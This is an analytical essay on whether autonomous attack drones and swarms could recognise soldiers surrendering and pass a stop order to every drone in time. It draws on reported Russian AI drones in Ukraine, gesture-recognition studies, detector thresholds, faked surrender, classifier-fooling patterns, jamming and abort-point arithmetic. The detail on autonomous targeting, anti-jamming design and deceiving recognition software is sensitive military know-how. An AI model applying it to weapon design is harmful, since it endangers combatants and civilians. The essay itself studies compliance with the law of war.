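The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a camera and a small commercial Nvidia computer. According to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian military intelligence says that the drone can fly and select targets by itself, and that it navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. An analyst quoted by UNITED24 Media describes the V2U's machine vision more modestly, as terminal guidance that works like a self-guiding warhead.

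These descriptions have different consequences for a surrendering soldier. If the V2U only homes in on a target that a person selected, that person had at least one chance to see him, but if it selects the target itself, perhaps nobody did. Neither account mentions any ability to recognise surrender or reports anyone surrendering to a V2U.

A later attack left much better physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones of another type, the Molniya, attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They believed that the drones had flown autonomously because:

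- the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator;
- the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals;
- an unencrypted Nvidia computer held terrain images and code showing which kinds of object the software had learned to attack.

Investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it chose its own target, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby.

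This is good evidence that the weapon could choose a target, though it comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article contains no picture of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but this does not show what the software running on them did.

The dead were civilians, whom the law protected whether or not they raised their hands, so the strike is weak evidence of how such a drone would treat a surrendering soldier. Someone standing beside the tanks with raised hands could not have signaled to an operator, and nothing suggests that software trained to find propane tanks would have responded to him. Because of the radio silence, even if one drone had turned away, it could not have radioed the reason to the other five.

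Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. As of late August 2026, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

### Drones whose targets people choose

Small groups of Ukrainian drones running software from the company Swarmer come closer to the definition of a swarm, but people set their targets. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a night mission in which three of these drones flew towards a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike.

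In this case, a person could have noticed a surrender before assigning the target. After that, stopping the attack would have depended on whether someone was still watching and whether the drones would accept a cancellation. Neither is clear from the published account.

The same questions arise with homing drones, which are far more common than autonomous ones. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. CSIS reports that the range at which such drones' software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 300 metres in 15 seconds and a kilometre in 50 seconds. Better recognition software can therefore give soldiers more time to surrender after the operator has targeted them.

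CSIS found that Ukrainian operators could override the automatic functions. An operator can use those extra seconds to save a life, but only if the link works and somebody is watching.

### Why neither outcome is easy to prove

Suppose the eight drones kill the squad after losing their radio links. To show that the drones ignored a surrender, an investigator needs evidence that the soldiers raised their hands, that they did so early enough for the drones to turn away, and that no human was steering. The investigator can rarely establish the order of events from bodies and fragments. The drones' cameras may have recorded everything, but a drone that explodes usually destroys its recording, and without a radio link it could not have sent a copy elsewhere.

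Sending a second drone afterwards does not solve this. The pilots who inspected the Bakhmut test site by drone could count the dead but could not see what the soldiers had been doing a few minutes earlier.

Written records can also leave out a surrender. In a video from Iraq in 2004, a man gets out of his vehicle with his hands raised or behind his head, and a helicopter then fires at him. Channel 4 News reports that the military log of the attack does not mention the apparent surrender.

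Footage is just as important when soldiers kill prisoners directly. JURIST's *UN experts find Russia increasing executions of Ukrainian POWs* (2025) reports that United Nations monitors had recorded 79 executions in 24 incidents since August 2024. The monitors had video or photographs for every incident, so the count may well omit killings that nobody filmed.

It is even harder to prove that an autonomous drone spared someone because they surrendered. It might have turned away because it lost sight of its target or developed a fault, and the survivors would know only that it left. In Anitin's case, the pilot and his commander could explain their decision, but only an autonomous drone's logs could show why it turned away, if it kept any and returned with them.

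Some of the Russian drones failed to explode, and investigators learned a good deal from their computers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) therefore overstates the problem in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* by arguing that nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted when it flew without a link. If investigators found software with no category for surrender, they could show, without footage of a particular killing, that the drone would have ignored raised hands even if its camera had recorded them perfectly.

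But investigators would need to read the software. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies encrypt theirs to stop the enemy from copying it, which would also hinder an outside investigator. The army that launched the drones could supply the code and any surviving logs, but it would be providing evidence against itself.

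## Can a machine tell that someone is surrendering?

Even if a drone's software had a category for surrender, investigators would still need to know how often the software applied it correctly. No army or manufacturer appears to have published that figure for any weapon. There also seems to be no public dataset of real battlefield surrenders filmed from drones, though armies may hold private ones. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which proposes marking medical units and wounded soldiers so that machines can recognise them, suggests that researchers could build a related dataset from the many videos online.

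The public evidence comes from related research, mostly on people signalling to rescue drones. To recognise a surrender, the software has to find the person, identify their posture, keep track of who adopted it, and judge what it means. If each of these four steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

### Finding the person

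Detectors trained on ground-level photographs do much worse on pictures from drones, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade of research. In an image taken from high up, a person may fill only a few pixels.

Marcu, Costea and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time body pose non-verbal communication with a consistency-based reliability measure*, measured how the detection of people from a drone worsens with distance. They inserted moving human figures at various distances into a four-minute 4K drone video of a park and ran a standard detector on it. Between 10 and 50 metres, the detector found the figures about 95 per cent of the time and located roughly 15 of the 17 body joints. Both measures fell steeply between 50 and 80 metres, and beyond 100 metres it found almost nobody. *Learning to Understand Body Language from Flight through Robust 3D Avatar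 Placing* (2026) reports an earlier decline, with detection staying above 94 per cent only up to 15 metres.

These distances are short for a weapon. CSIS reported that homing software in Ukraine recognises targets from an average of one kilometre. A drone may therefore lock on to a shape long before its camera can show what the person's arms are doing. A longer lens would put more pixels on the person but narrow the drone's view.

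Training on aerial pictures helps too. In *FlyPose*, Farooq, Brenner and Stütz (2026) improved person detection by an average of 6.8 points across several drone datasets, on a 0–100 scale that penalises both misses and false detections. On UAV-Human, a difficult drone dataset, they improved the score for locating body joints by 16.3 points. Their software takes about 20 milliseconds per picture on a small computer, and they flew it aboard a quadcopter.

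### Reading the posture

*A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (Pandey, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) tested gesture recognition on 119 public videos of eight people signalling to a hovering drone roughly 6.5 to 8.4 metres away. The software had to tell whether a person was pointing left, pointing right or doing neither.

A general-purpose pose detector with fixed rules about arm angles was right in 80 per cent of the video frames, but it wrongly reported a pointing arm in 17 to 19 per cent of the neutral frames. A modified detector, trained on some of the participants, was right 99 per cent of the time on the rest and almost never reported a gesture that was not there. The same detector, trained instead on computer-generated people, was right only 68 per cent of the time on real ones.

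The system labels a man with both arms raised "neutral", the same as a man with both arms down, so the 99 per cent figure does not show that it can recognise surrender. A detector retrained to separate the two would probably work well at seven metres in clear air.

Marcu and colleagues studied a wider range of messages, including "come to me", "go away" and "we have a deal", though not surrender. Their best model identified 93 per cent correctly in indoor videos of three people. They then filmed nine people outdoors from a drone up to about 65 metres away. The detector still found most of the body joints, but the researchers judged that the messages were not classified satisfactorily.

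Some of the highest published accuracy figures are unreliable. A 2021 paper claimed about 99 per cent accuracy on rescue gestures by six people. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, argues that the researchers probably mixed all the video frames together before setting aside a tenth for testing. The software would then have been tested on people it had already seen in training, so the figure would not show how well it recognises a stranger's gestures. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) adds that developers usually report accuracy on curated data and omit how well the system works through the aircraft's own video link.

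The viewing angle matters as much as the distance. An attack drone often dives from above, and from there a person's raised arms overlap their head and shoulders. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026) tested general vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on aerial images, but its tasks did not include gestures. All twelve models in one comparison did worse on images taken from straight overhead than on those taken at a shallow angle, and ten did worse on images from the greatest height. Even Astra, one of the strongest models tested, lost about 12 points on the overhead images and 16 on those from the greatest height. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026), a meta-analysis of research on aerial video, concludes that altitude, view and object size determine accuracy, and that larger models help little.

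### Two seconds of video

Marcu and colleagues' models used two seconds of video for each judgement, and the computation took no more than about 11 milliseconds on a small onboard computer. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 40 metres in two seconds. If its camera first shows the soldiers' joints clearly at 50 metres, the drone is 10 metres away from them when the software makes its first judgement. It then has half a second to turn.

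A single picture is quicker to collect but easier to misread. *Dynamic Gesture Recognition in Ultra-Range Distance for Effective Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), which describes a system that works at distances of up to 28 metres, notes that a snapshot of someone waving can look like a "stop" gesture.

A drone also takes time to start turning. In six simulated flights, Pandey and colleagues' drone began to turn 1.03 to 1.30 seconds after a person changed gesture. At 20 metres a second, a drone would travel 21 to 26 metres in that time. Designers can gain time by making the drone slow down or circle before it attacks, though this gives the enemy longer to shoot at it.

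### Keeping track of who surrendered

Suppose drone A records the third man from the left dropping his rifle. Drone B, arriving from the other side, must identify the same man. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) tested a related task, matching people between pictures taken from a drone and from the ground. The software's top match was correct 36 per cent of the time when the drone flew at 10 metres and 15.9 per cent at 15 metres. Even at 10 metres, the right person was among its top ten matches only 51 per cent of the time.

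Following someone through an unbroken video is much easier. In Marcu and colleagues' outdoor clips, the software tracked the person in about 95 per cent of frames, though each clip featured one person whom the camera operator had deliberately kept in view. Drones could also share each soldier's position on a map instead of his appearance. That should work if the soldiers stay still and the position errors are smaller than the distances between soldiers. If the software swaps the tracks of a soldier who has surrendered and one who is still shooting, it protects the shooter and targets the man who surrendered.

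### From posture to intent

Sparrow thinks a machine must read a soldier's intentions to recognise surrender, whereas Wood thinks a clear outward sign is enough. The results so far suggest that software can read large, deliberate gestures at close range but does badly with subtle ones. Marcu and colleagues also tried footage of ordinary face-to-face interactions, which they expected to be too subtle. Their twelve models picked the right attitude out of eight about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. This limitation matters less for surrender, because the law requires a positive act and does not protect a soldier who merely looks beaten.

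Context still matters, because people raise their arms to throw a grenade, pass up a box or wave to a friend. A drone might at least recognise when its reading is doubtful. Marcu and colleagues had their software predict a person's next movements, classify the prediction, and repeat this ten times. On most of their datasets, the clips that kept the same label were more likely to be right. But under some simplifying assumptions, they also proved that repeated agreement cannot raise the probability of being right above a ceiling:

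ceiling = (*r* × *g*) / (1 + *r* × *g*)

*r* measures how strongly the classifier favours the correct label over its closest rival, and *g* measures how strongly the predicted movements resemble the correct class. If both are 3, the ceiling is 9/10, or 90 per cent. If both are 1.1, the ceiling is 1.21/2.21, or about 55 per cent, even if the label never changes. A drone that has trouble telling raised hands from a raised rifle could therefore give the same wrong answer every time, and nothing would prompt its software to ask for help.

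### Smoke, darkness and thermal cameras

The detector that scored 99 per cent for Pandey and colleagues scored 89 per cent in simulated fog with 20 metres of visibility, and 1 per cent with 10 metres. Its training videos contained no fog, so more varied training should help. The general-purpose detector was right 77 per cent of the time at 10 metres of visibility when it used distances instead of colours. But the researchers had estimated those distances from the pictures without fog, so a real sensor in fog might do worse. With 5 metres of visibility, nearly everything failed.

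After such a failure, the drone follows its default behaviour. Abdalla and Baidya (2025), in *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing*, built a drone that hovers when it misses a hand signal. A weapon that attacks unless it detects a surrender continues its attack instead, so smoke that hides surrendering soldiers' hands makes an unlawful strike more likely.

Thermal cameras detect body heat, so they work in the dark and through some kinds of smoke. None of these gesture tests used one. A thermal image should show raised arms, but a white flag or a dropped rifle at the same temperature as the ground may hardly stand out. An army that attacks at night would need separate error rates for its thermal camera, because accuracy in daylight is a poor guide to them.

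### The wounded, and squads that split

An unconscious soldier can't give a sign of surrender for a detector to find. A person lying still could be dead, wounded, asleep or taking aim. *ATRACT* (2026) presents a robotic system to support casualty triage, which suggests that machines may eventually help to find the wounded. But an attack drone may have only seconds to assess someone, so it may not get the second look that a medical team can take by sending its drone back.

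A designer could have the swarm hold fire on anyone who lies motionless after a nearby explosion. This would protect many wounded people without requiring the swarm to diagnose them, but it would also spare soldiers who play dead. The rule would be most useful between strikes, when many of the people still in view may be wounded.

Software could also mistake one soldier's surrender for the whole squad's if it doesn't track who made the gesture. Gesture systems for drones normally look for one operator, and *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* criticises earlier systems for accepting any hand they detect.

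Now suppose that five of eight soldiers surrender and three keep fighting. The software recognises a surrender 90 per cent of the time, and wrongly labels a soldier who is still fighting as surrendering 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it labels all eight correctly is about 51 per cent (0.9^5 × 0.95^3), and the chance that it misses at least one of the five who surrendered is about 41 per cent. Even if every label is correct, an explosion aimed at a soldier who is still fighting can kill one who has surrendered and is standing two metres away.

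### Twenty surrenders in a thousand engagements

Suppose an army's drones carry out 1,000 engagements, and the target surrenders in 20 of them. A detector catches 90 per cent of the surrenders and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other 980 engagements. It therefore detects 18 surrenders, misses 2 and raises 49 false alarms. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27 per cent, are real surrenders.

The detector looks bad to the commander because it has interrupted 49 lawful attacks, and nearly three out of four of its alarms were wrong. He may be tempted to raise the threshold, so that the software needs stronger evidence to report a surrender. The table shows what could happen, using invented error rates for a low and a high threshold.

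| Threshold | Surrenders found | Surrenders missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 95%, wrong on 15%) | 19 | 1 | 147 | 11% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrong on 5%) | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| High (catches 60%, wrong on 0.5%) | 12 | 8 | 5 | 71% |

Moving from the middle to the high setting gives the commander back 44 attacks and makes the alarms look much more trustworthy, but the drones then miss eight surrenders instead of two. The commander may never find out, because a missed surrender produces no alarm. Nardacci argues that anyone who tunes a detector to avoid false alarms, when doing so makes it miss more surrenders, should document the reasons and have them reviewed.

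The commander has a better option if the drones can circle while an operator checks the alarms. Suppose the operator correctly dismisses 44 of the 49 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one real surrender. The army regains the same 44 attacks, but the drones strike after three surrenders instead of eight. The operator reviews only 67 of the 1,000 cases. These don't include the two surrenders that the software missed, so the threshold should stay low enough to keep that number small.

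The same detector gives very different results where surrender is common. If 200 of the 1,000 targets surrender, perhaps because they belong to a starving garrison, the detector finds 180 of them, misses 20 and raises 40 false alarms. Now 82 per cent of its alarms are real, but it misses ten times as many surrenders as before. A commander who judged the weapon only by how often its alarms were right would trust it more here, even though it would kill more people who had surrendered.

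### What an enemy could do with a machine that always stops

If raising their hands always makes the drones leave, soldiers have a good reason to do it even when they don't mean to surrender. Suppose that soldiers fake a surrender in 200 of the 980 engagements without a real one, and the detector also flags 90 per cent of the fakes as surrenders. The commander then gets 237 alarms, of which 18 are real surrenders, 180 are fakes and 39 are ordinary mistakes. A sharper camera would not help to tell the fakes from the real surrenders, because the soldiers raise their hands in both.

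An enemy could also attack the recognition software. Nardacci notes that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Soldiers might wear a printed pattern that the software mistakes for raised hands, or prop up dummies beside a machine gun.

Sparrow calls it illegal to fake a surrender to a machine and resume fighting once the machine has gone. The law may be less clear, because Article 37 bans perfidy used to kill, injure or capture an enemy, and a soldier who fakes surrender only to send a drone away may do none of those things. Sparrow also points out that nobody may discover the trick unless the weapon records it or transmits the video. A recording on board may be lost if the enemy then shoots the drone down.

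The simplest defence against a faked surrender is to keep watching. A drone that holds fire but stays overhead denies the fakers most of what they wanted, because they must remain in the open with their hands up and away from their weapons. They are also not fighting, which is much of what the attacking commander wanted. If they pick up their rifles, the drone can record it. This works only if another drone takes over before the battery runs out, or the watch ends before then, and if the software keeps track of each person.

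Holding fire also carries less risk with a drone than with an infantryman, who could be killed if he accepts a false surrender. The exception is a drone that is protecting troops on the ground.

Calling a human makes sense when the drone has a working link and can safely wait for an answer. An operator may know that the same squad faked a surrender an hour earlier, or that an order to surrender has just gone out on enemy radio. But 237 alarms would give him far more work than 67, and if he sees mostly fakes, he may start to dismiss real surrenders by habit. Nardacci wants the checks before deployment to include attempts to fool the system. They should also measure how operators respond after a long run of fakes.

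### Signals made for machines

States could agree on a surrender signal that machines can detect easily, rather than relying on machines to interpret people's behaviour. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* proposes signs that work for both ordinary and infrared cameras. A similar panel for surrender could be much easier to detect than a posture. A panel one metre wide at 500 metres looks as wide to a camera as a forearm 10 centimetres thick at 50 metres. In clear conditions, a drone flying at 20 metres per second might therefore recognise the panel 25 seconds before impact, compared with 2.5 seconds for the forearm.

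A radio beacon could work through smoke and darkness, but an army that jams radio frequencies to stop drones may also block its own soldiers' surrender signals. Autonomous drones are most useful in battles with this kind of jamming. The beacon also has to identify who is surrendering. If it only signals that someone nearby has surrendered, the drones must either spare everyone in the trench or risk attacking the person who surrendered.

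Neither kind of signal can prove that a surrender is sincere. A signal can protect people only if everyone knows it, so an enemy can also misuse it by switching on a beacon beside an ammunition store or spreading a panel over a gun. A serial number or secret code could show that the message came from a genuine device, but not that the device's owner intends to surrender.

Many people would also be unable to use one. Sparrow doubts that militias would ever have beacons, and an unconscious soldier could not switch one on. An army that fears desertion has little reason to issue a device that makes surrender easier, and its officers could confiscate any that soldiers obtained themselves. An agreed signal would therefore be a useful addition to raised hands, but not a replacement for them.

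### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be drone footage of people surrendering, or acting it out realistically, together with footage of people making similar movements for other reasons. The comparison footage should include soldiers raising rifles, throwing grenades, waving and carrying loads on their shoulders. The UAV-Human dataset offers a model for the design. *Heatmap Pooling Network for Action Recognition from RGB Videos* (2025) describes it as containing 155 actions by 119 people in 45 settings, by day and by night. Its standard tests use 30 people who do not appear in the training videos.

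A surrender dataset would also need thermal footage and scenes with smoke, wounded people, squads in which only some members surrender, steep camera angles and distances of several hundred metres. Researchers would have to run the software on the drone's own camera and computer, and report missed surrenders and false alarms separately for each condition. They should also report how far away the drone was when it recognised each surrender, because recognition after the last abort point comes too late to stop the attack.

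Experienced drone pilots should then judge the same footage, with the same few seconds to decide. The legal standard is what a reasonable combatant would have recognised, and nobody seems to have measured that for someone watching through a drone's camera. If software missed no more surrenders than careful pilots did, including in bad conditions and with people it had not seen before, it would be hard to maintain that only humans can recognise surrender. Commanders would have no good reason to rely on the software against infantry if it matched the pilots only at ten metres in clear weather.

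## Would the order to stop reach every drone in time?

Suppose recognition works. Of the eight drones flying at the infantry squad, drone A has the clearest view. Twenty seconds before it would strike, its software detects that the soldiers have raised their hands, and it turns away. The other seven drones are further back, with smoke between them and the squad. Their latest shared picture is half a minute old and shows the soldiers with rifles.

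A drone attacking alone would only have to turn away itself, but in a swarm, news of the surrender has to reach the seven other drones by radio, early enough for each of them to turn away. The message also has to include the reason A turned away, or another drone may take over A's target.

### A dropped target comes back

Designers want drones to take over each other's targets. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes US Air Force trials in 2021 in which four small bombs communicated after release to decide which would hit which target. The drone expert David Hambling explained the plan for a full swarm in Forces News' *AI-powered swarms that pick their own targets*. A human commander approves some targets, the drones divide them up, and a reconnaissance drone assesses the damage. Follow-up drones then go to "anything that's not destroyed", which would include an unhurt squad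 with its hands up.

If A only deletes the squad from its own list, the other seven drones still hold copies. When the drones next compare lists, the software may treat the missing entry as a gap and restore it from an older copy. Database engineers dealt with this problem decades ago by replacing each deleted item with a dated record of the deletion, which cancels any older copy it is compared with. In a swarm, the record might be "the soldiers at this position surrendered at 14:03:10".

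The engineers also had to decide how long the drones should keep a record of a surrender. If the drones discard it after ten minutes, a drone that reconnects after fifteen minutes out of contact can put the squad back on every drone's target list. The record takes very little memory, so each drone can keep it until landing, unless someone records a hostile act by those soldiers.

### The duty to tell the team

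Levesque and colleagues, who defined the persistent goal for a single agent, also worked out what a team needs. In their example, one driver leads another home. If the follower pulls over with car trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on. Similarly, the other seven drones could mistake A's turn for a sign of damage or a low battery.

To prevent this, Levesque and colleagues defined a joint persistent goal. A team has such a goal *p*, relative to a reason *q*, if all of the following hold:

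1. The members mutually believe that *p* is not true now. (Mutual belief means that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on.)
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants *p* to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false, each member either keeps pursuing *p* or has privately learned that the goal is finished and is trying to make this known to the whole team.

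The third condition requires A to tell the others, but the 1990 version lets a member switch from pursuing the goal to reporting on it only if the goal has been achieved or is impossible. In the squad's case, the surrender makes *q* ("the squad is still fighting") false, but *p* ("the squad is destroyed") is still neither true nor impossible. Read literally, the definition would have A keep attacking people it had registered as surrendered until the whole team knew of the surrender. The computer scientist Milind Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), used a version in which a member may also stop and report when it learns that *q* is false.

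In either version, the members who have not yet received the news keep going. Levesque and colleagues defend this because a team would break up if its members gave up whenever they suspected that someone else had. Cohen and Levesque (1991) argue in *Teamwork* that accepting such duties lets members share the work despite certain failures and misunderstandings. In most teamwork, a member who continues too long only wastes effort, but a member of the squad that does so strikes people who have surrendered.

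### Helicopter teams that lost track of each other

Tambe turned to the theory after his own software had failed. He was building simulated pilots for companies of up to eight attack helicopters, which flew in a simulator made for military training. At first his team wrote the coordination by hand, case by case. It broke down repeatedly during demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996:

- A company commander ended a fight and flew home alone, leaving the other helicopters at the battle position.
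- A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without reporting it, so the company planned a needless detour around it.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

The first two failures resemble the squad's case, since one member had information that ended a task and the others did not receive it.

Tambe's replacement, STEAM, was a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork. They require a pilot that learns a team task is achieved, impossible or pointless to broadcast this to the team, along with any details the others need for their next task. For example, a pilot that spots a tank on the route broadcasts the tank's position and says that the flight plan is cancelled because of it. Tambe reported that STEAM dealt with all nine failures on his list, and that the pilot teams had taken part in about ten large simulated exercises. This is good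 evidence that a general duty to report prevents such breakdowns when the radio works. The exercises he describes did not test surrender.

If the scouts cannot do their job, STEAM also has another group with the right abilities take over. A swarm that used the same rules would need to distinguish "A cannot attack the squad", which calls for a substitute, from "no drone may attack the squad", which ends the task.

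Radio traffic has a cost and can give away a position, so a STEAM pilot does not report everything. It sends a message only if

τ × *C* > *c*

where τ is the probability that its teammates lack the information, *C* is the cost of the confusion that would follow, and *c* is the cost of sending. Suppose *c* is 1 and τ is 10 per cent. If the designer counts only a wasted warhead, at a cost of 5, the left side is 0.5 and the drone stays silent. If the designer sets the cost of hitting people who have surrendered at 1,000, the left side is 100 and the drone transmits.

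To estimate τ, STEAM assumes that teammates in the same place can see the same things, which would be wrong if only A can see past the smoke. Tambe had good reason to limit messages, because teams that reported everything sent ten to twenty times as many as his selective teams did. But surrenders are rare, so a swarm could report every one without adding many messages.

STEAM has a weaker message for doubtful cases, which warns of a possible problem with a task without cancelling it. A drone that estimates a 30 per cent probability of surrender could send such a message to make the others hold off until one of them has looked more closely.

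### Seven receivers and a bad radio

STEAM's team leader repeats a message if the others do not answer in time, but Tambe left unreliable radio links for future work. Computer scientists have proved that part of the problem of unreliable links has no solution. In the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978, two generals must attack together or not at all, and the enemy may capture any messenger. The first general will not attack unless he knows that his message arrived. The second can confirm that it did, but then he needs to know that his confirmation arrived, and so on without end.

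Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that the generals can attack only if they have common knowledge of the attack, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Messages that might not arrive cannot create common knowledge. Any correct method therefore guarantees that neither general ever attacks, as *Common knowledge revisited* states. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), this was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

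Stopping is easier because the drones do not have to stop together. It does no harm if B turns away before C has received the message. Each drone can therefore obey the first stop it receives without checking whether the others agree. A designer who applied the joint persistent goal strictly, releasing the drones from it only once they had mutual belief, would recreate the generals' problem. Requiring mutual belief may be too strict even for acting together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, give an example of joint behaviour without common belief.

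Each of the seven drones still has to receive at least one message. Suppose each message has a 0.7 chance of reaching a given drone, and A sends the stop three times. The chance that a drone misses all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If the losses are independent, the chance that all seven drones receive the stop is:

(1 − 0.3³)⁷ ≈ 83 per cent

So in about one attack in six, at least one drone flies on. If A sends the stop only once, all seven drones receive it 8 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if A sends it five times. It also helps if every drone that receives the stop passes it on, since a drone that A cannot reach may be close to one that A has reached.

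Jamming breaks the assumption of independence, because a jammer that blocks the first message will probably block the next four as well. If a jammer silences A completely in one attack out of five, repeating the message cannot raise the chance of success above 80 per cent.

### A stop order or an expiring permission

If a stop order is lost, the drone that should have received it continues its attack. A designer can instead make permission to attack expire unless it is renewed, so that a drone that receives no message breaks off.

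The United States Air Force chose the second for its nuclear bombers. Its 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, written for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described a system called "Fail Safe". Bombers would take off on warning of an attack, fly to a set point on their route, and turn back there unless they received a "go" word. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reports that crews who received the order to proceed still had to check it with their base. President Eisenhower approved the arrangement in 1958 under the name Positive Control, according to the National Security Archive.

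In tests, the "go" word reached 95 per cent of the bombers. In a real war, the other 5 per cent would have turned back, a risk the Air Force accepted. If the bombers had instead flown on unless recalled, and the recall had reached the same share, 5 per cent would have continued towards the Soviet Union after a false alarm.

The bombers needed permission only once, but soldiers can surrender at any moment, so drones would need their permission renewed until they strike. Suppose the operator's station sends a renewal every second, and each renewal lasts five seconds and has a 0.7 chance of reaching a given drone. A drone breaks off by mistake only if it misses five renewals in a row, which happens in just under 3 per cent of 20-second approaches. If the station stops sending renewals when the soldiers raise their hands, every drone loses its permission within five seconds, even if all signals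 are jammed.

| | Stop order, sent three times | Five-second permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message loss | At least one drone misses the stop in 17% of attacks | Each drone has a 3% chance of abandoning a lawful attack |
| Complete jamming | All seven drones attack the surrendered squad | All seven drones break off, whether or not the squad has surrendered |

The permission protects the squad only if the renewals stop when the squad surrenders. If A's report fails to reach the operator's station, the station keeps renewing the permission and the other drones attack with valid permission. If renewals are sent on a timer, receiving one shows only that the radio works. Each renewal should depend on a recent look at the squad, by a person or by a drone with a clear view. A drone that has received a report of surrender should ignore later renewals.

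### The military objection

An army will object that an expiring permission gives the enemy an easy way to defeat every attack. Soldiers who hear drones coming could switch on a jammer and carry on fighting once the drones have left. DroneXL (2026) calls electronic warfare the main reason that drone offensives stall, and an expiring permission would make it even more effective.

The trend in design is in the opposite direction. The HG-STR method, from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, is meant to keep a swarm working when jamming breaks up its network. It gives each drone its own picture of nearby drones, targets and search areas, and a memory that fills the gaps when the drone loses sight of something (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations*). In the paper's simulations, the swarm kept a 94 per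 cent success rate even when its radios had a very short range. Press reports gave a kill rate of 100 per cent, but DroneXL dismisses that figure as noise and stresses that HG-STR is a published algorithm, not a fielded weapon.

IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* reports that the software represents a target by its location and the damage still needed to destroy it. If a squad raised their hands, neither value would change. A memory that lets a drone keep operating through jamming also keeps the record of the target from before the surrender. A designer could also use that memory to record surrenders, but the published descriptions don't mention this.

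A drone could stop as soon as it loses contact or finish its mission regardless. The simplest compromise is to limit the time and area of its attack. The Pentagon's 2012 directive limited the time an attack may take. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), adds a limit on the area, as Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes. People can set the area limit before launch by drawing it on a map. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed its own target but relied on a map drawn by a human.

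Neither limit gives much protection to a squad that surrenders inside the area before the time runs out. If an army lengthens the permission from five seconds to two minutes so that its drones can fly through jamming, a drone may strike people who surrendered almost two minutes earlier.

Limiting the type of target helps more. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, operators steered 117 quadcopters towards Russian air bases. When a drone lost its signal, onboard software that the Ukrainians had trained on images of long-range bombers took over. Scientific American reports the operation as an advance in autonomy. The fallback was also sensible, because a parked bomber cannot surrender. A commander could let the permission to attack last five seconds for infantry, a minute for tanks and an hour for radars. Jamming would then still protect soldiers on foot, but not the equipment.

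A further compromise would let a drone without a link keep attacking infantry only while its own camera had a clear view of them and detected no surrender. This rule would be only as reliable as the recognition software, which in published tests does badly beyond about 50 metres.

Even under the strictest rule, the army could still use artillery, which does not need a radio link to the shell. But the targeted soldiers may gain little if the commander responds to jamming by shelling them. The case for an expiring permission is strongest where the commander can wait for the link to return and then send the drones again.

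### The last abort point

An order to stop can reach every drone and still come too late. Forces News reported that Benjamin Obese-Jecty, a British MP and former infantry officer, told Parliament he worried about knowing whether a target is still valid "right up to the last safe moment". The last safe moment to stop a drone depends on how quickly it responds, how sharply it can turn, and how far it must stay from the soldiers.

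Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres a second takes one second to respond to an order to stop and can then accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared. After that second, it needs √(2*d*/10) seconds to move *d* metres sideways.

- If it can disarm its warhead and only has to miss the soldiers by 2 metres, the turn takes about 0.6 seconds. The last abort point is about 33 metres from the squad.
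- If the warhead will explode wherever the drone comes down, and it has to land 15 metres to one side, the turn takes about 1.7 seconds. The last abort point is about 55 metres away.

Both distances double if the drone flies twice as fast. A designer can therefore give people more time to surrender by slowing the drone's final approach or by fitting a warhead that it can disarm in flight. With the five-second permission and a warhead that cannot be disarmed, soldiers would have to surrender nearly eight seconds before impact to be safe from every drone, so the squad, which has 20 seconds, would survive.

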